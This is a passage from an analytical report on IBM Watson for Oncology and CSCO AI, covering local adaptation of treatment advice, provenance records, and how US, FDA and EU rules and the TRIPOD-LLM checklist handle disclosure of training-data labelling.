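IBM said it could adapt Watson to local practice, drug supplies and costs, and that it had introduced tools to make this quicker and cheaper. Watson's advice has to be adapted even between countries that share a guideline. Jeng-Fong Chiou of the Taipei Cancer Center said that Taiwan used the same guidelines as American doctors but that Taiwanese patients often received lower doses to limit side effects, so Chiou's oncologists would have to adjust Watson's advice.

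The doctors at Bumrungrad in Bangkok, who had added local treatments to Watson, saw little point in having it repeat them. Nan Chen, the programme manager, described their reaction: "You don't need to turn around and put those treatments in Watson."

Chen's doctors had a point, because advice can improve a decision only when it differs from what the doctor would have done. In the example of 100 patients at two hospitals, the program and the second hospital disagreed on 20 of them. If engineers localise the program until it always matches the second hospital, those disagreements disappear, and the program can no longer lead that hospital's doctors to a better or worse treatment.

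Vincent The, who worked for MRDM, a Dutch company helping to introduce Watson in the Netherlands, had a similar complaint about agreement rates. He told STAT that the company wanted to know "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking". He thought Watson was maturing but wasn't yet good enough for MRDM's purposes.

A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by changing the program's advice to fit local facts but not local opinions. If a drug is unavailable or unaffordable, recommending it wastes the doctor's time, so the program should offer the nearest substitute. If the local doctors simply prefer another treatment, the program should show their preference next to the original advice.

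The provenance record needs an entry for every local change, giving its author, date and reason, because some reasons stop applying. When Korea's national insurance began to pay for biologic drugs, a change made because patients couldn't afford them would have become wrong. An engineer could find and undo such changes if the record listed cost as the reason, but not if it listed only the hospital's preference for older chemotherapy.

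Localised advice is more useful to people who didn't write it, such as the doctors at the Mongolian hospital without oncologists. These doctors were also the least likely to notice which parts of the advice came from New York and which from Bangkok, so they needed the record more than Bumrungrad did.

### China's national version

CSCO AI, the breast cancer system of the Chinese Society of Clinical Oncology (CSCO), is based on practice across China. *Assessing the decision quality of artificial intelligence and oncologists of different experience* reports that the 2021 version shows the guideline basis, scientific evidence, doses and side effects for each treatment, and marks specific drug programmes as Level I or Level II recommendations.

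A doctor who doubts the advice can therefore look up the guideline, whereas Watson's users couldn't look up MSK's preferences. The system also lists drugs that Chinese hospitals use, which removes a common cause of disagreement with Watson. It matched doctors' choices for 80.4% of 537 patients. Wu and colleagues report that the odds of a match were about twice as high for patients aged 55 or under as for older ones. Watson's advice had also tended to match doctors' choices less often for older patients.

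The 80.4% is higher than the agreement rates in the large Chinese tests of Watson in breast cancer, but the patients were different. It also measures agreement between Chinese guidelines and the practice of Chinese doctors, many of whom follow those guidelines, so a high rate is to be expected. The rate doesn't show that the remaining 105 or so patients received the wrong treatment.

The provenance record for CSCO AI would still not show how many experts contributed their experience or how many hospitals they came from. CSCO also bases its guidelines on both the quality of the evidence and how easily Chinese patients can get a drug, so a Level II mark might reflect a weaker trial or a higher price. A national system replaces one hospital's preferences with a country's, which suits most patients in that country, but its users still need to know which parts of its advice go beyond the evidence.

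### What the law requires in December 2026

Neither American nor South Korean regulators required IBM to run a clinical trial before selling Watson, according to Yoon Sup Choi, the venture capitalist who wrote about medical AI. Pilar Ossorio, the law professor, thought they should have. She told STAT that a seller should first have to prove that such a product is safe and effective. Requiring a provenance record would demand much less of sellers, but no current rule clearly entitles hospitals to one.

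| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | Would it have covered Watson? | Must hospitals learn who labelled the cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US certification rule, HTI-1 | Repeal takes effect on 28 December | Only as part of certified records software | No |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Revised in January 2026; not binding | Probably, as a medical device | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Due to apply to medical devices from August 2028 | Yes, if sold in the EU | Not necessarily; regulators can find out |
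| TRIPOD-LLM | Voluntary | No; it covers studies of language models | Readers of a study should |

#### The American certification rule

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software hospitals use to keep patients' records. Since January 2025, its HTI-1 rule has required certified software to display facts, called source attributes, about the predictive tools supplied with it. *Decision support interventions* (2024), ONC's guide to the requirement, defines a predictive tool as one that derives relationships from training data and produces a prediction, recommendation or similar output. Watson would have met that definition.

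But the rule makes a records company responsible only for the tools it supplies as part of its certified product. If a hospital buys a tool from another company, the records company doesn't have to fill in the attributes, even if the tool's advice appears inside the records company's software. IBM sold Watson directly or through intermediaries, and at some hospitals a nurse typed in the patients' details by hand, so the rule usually wouldn't have covered Watson.

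If a health records company had included Watson in its software, it would have had to describe the criteria for including cases in the training data, how well those data represented different groups of patients, and how relevant they were to the hospitals that would use the tool. It would also have had to name whoever tested the tool on outside data, or state that this information wasn't available. An honest description of the data's relevance should have mentioned that doctors at one New York hospital had invented the patients. The required disclosures don't include who chose the labels, how many people did so or how often they disagreed.

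The rule was stricter about simpler programs in one respect. A tool that applied a published guideline without learning from data had to cite that guideline. For a predictive tool, the list included references to any studies of its effect on patients' outcomes, or a notice that this information wasn't available, but not references to the research or guideline behind its advice.

Hospitals could add their own attributes to the list, so a careful buyer could have added one for who labelled the cases, but the developer had no duty to fill it in. ONC also accepted developers' own statements that they complied with the rule.

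Even these requirements are about to end. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final HTI-5 rule, presents its cuts as a way to reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and to "fully remove" the AI model cards, as these sets of source attributes are commonly called. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final rule drops only 14 criteria but still eliminates the model cards. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors, confirms that most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026.

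Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose, buy and check software.

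The commenters have the better argument. A purchasing committee has weeks to read about training data and can ask questions before it signs, while an oncologist with a patient in the room won't read about it. The discrimination rule is also a poor substitute for disclosure, because a program can treat every group of patients equally and still recommend one hospital's preferred drug to all of them.

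#### The FDA and the European Union

The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. A law passed in December 2016 exempts programs that recommend treatments to health professionals if the programs meet several conditions. The relevant condition here is that doctors must be able to review the basis for the advice independently and not rely mainly on the program. The FDA's guidance on these exemptions, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how they validated it.

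Watson would probably fail the condition and count as a device today, so IBM would need the FDA's permission to sell it. IBM could have argued that Watson met the condition because it displayed journal articles next to each treatment. But the articles weren't the basis for the advice, and Taewoo Kang, the Korean surgeon, couldn't tell from reading them why Watson had recommended a taxane.

If IBM had followed the guidance to keep its exemption, it would have disclosed that the advice was based on expert judgement. It could have done so in one sentence, without saying how many experts there were or where they disagreed. The FDA went further in January 2025, in draft guidance for AI programs that do count as devices, and asked manufacturers to describe the expertise of the people who labelled their data. That information goes first to the agency, and a hospital may never see it.

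Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem with Watson. It covers high-risk systems, which include most software that guides treatment, because European law treats such software as a medical device that an outside body must assess. Developers have to manage how they collect and label data, state their assumptions about what the data represent, and look for biases and gaps. The data must also suit the geographical setting where people will use the system. A developer who wanted to sell Amsterdam hospitals a system trained on New York's treatment choices would have to explain why those choices were suitable there.

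The Act also requires developers to prepare technical documentation for regulators, covering the origin of the data and the labelling procedure. Hospitals receive instructions for use, which must include relevant information about the training data "when appropriate". A developer might decide that the number of labellers isn't relevant.

None of this applies to cancer software yet. The Act set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI in medical devices, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 August 2028.

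#### Reporting standards and contracts

Journals and researchers have gone further than lawmakers on labels. TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 for medical studies of language models, includes a section on annotation, or labelling. Researchers should report how they labelled the data, how many people did the work, what share of the data more than one person labelled, how well the labellers agreed, and what background and experience they had.

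Those items would supply several of the details missing from Watson's record. But the checklist is voluntary and applies to published studies, so a company can sell a product without publishing anything that follows it. Even a well-reported study describes the model it tested, which may differ from the version a hospital buys two years later.

Hospitals can still demand this information. Nonalgorithmic recommends that the purchase contract require the 31 source attributes that HTI-5 removes, both at purchase and with every update. A hospital buying AI treatment advice should also require the number and background of the labellers, the rule for settling their disagreements, and the known departures from its own guideline. It could also ask to run test patients through the system before paying.

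A large hospital group can insist on such terms because a vendor wants its business. The hospital in Ulaanbaatar had no cancer specialists to draft the questions or judge the answers, and its majority owner also ran the Watson programme in Bangkok. A public rule would help hospitals like that one most, because the vendor would have to supply the record whether or not the buyer knew to ask.
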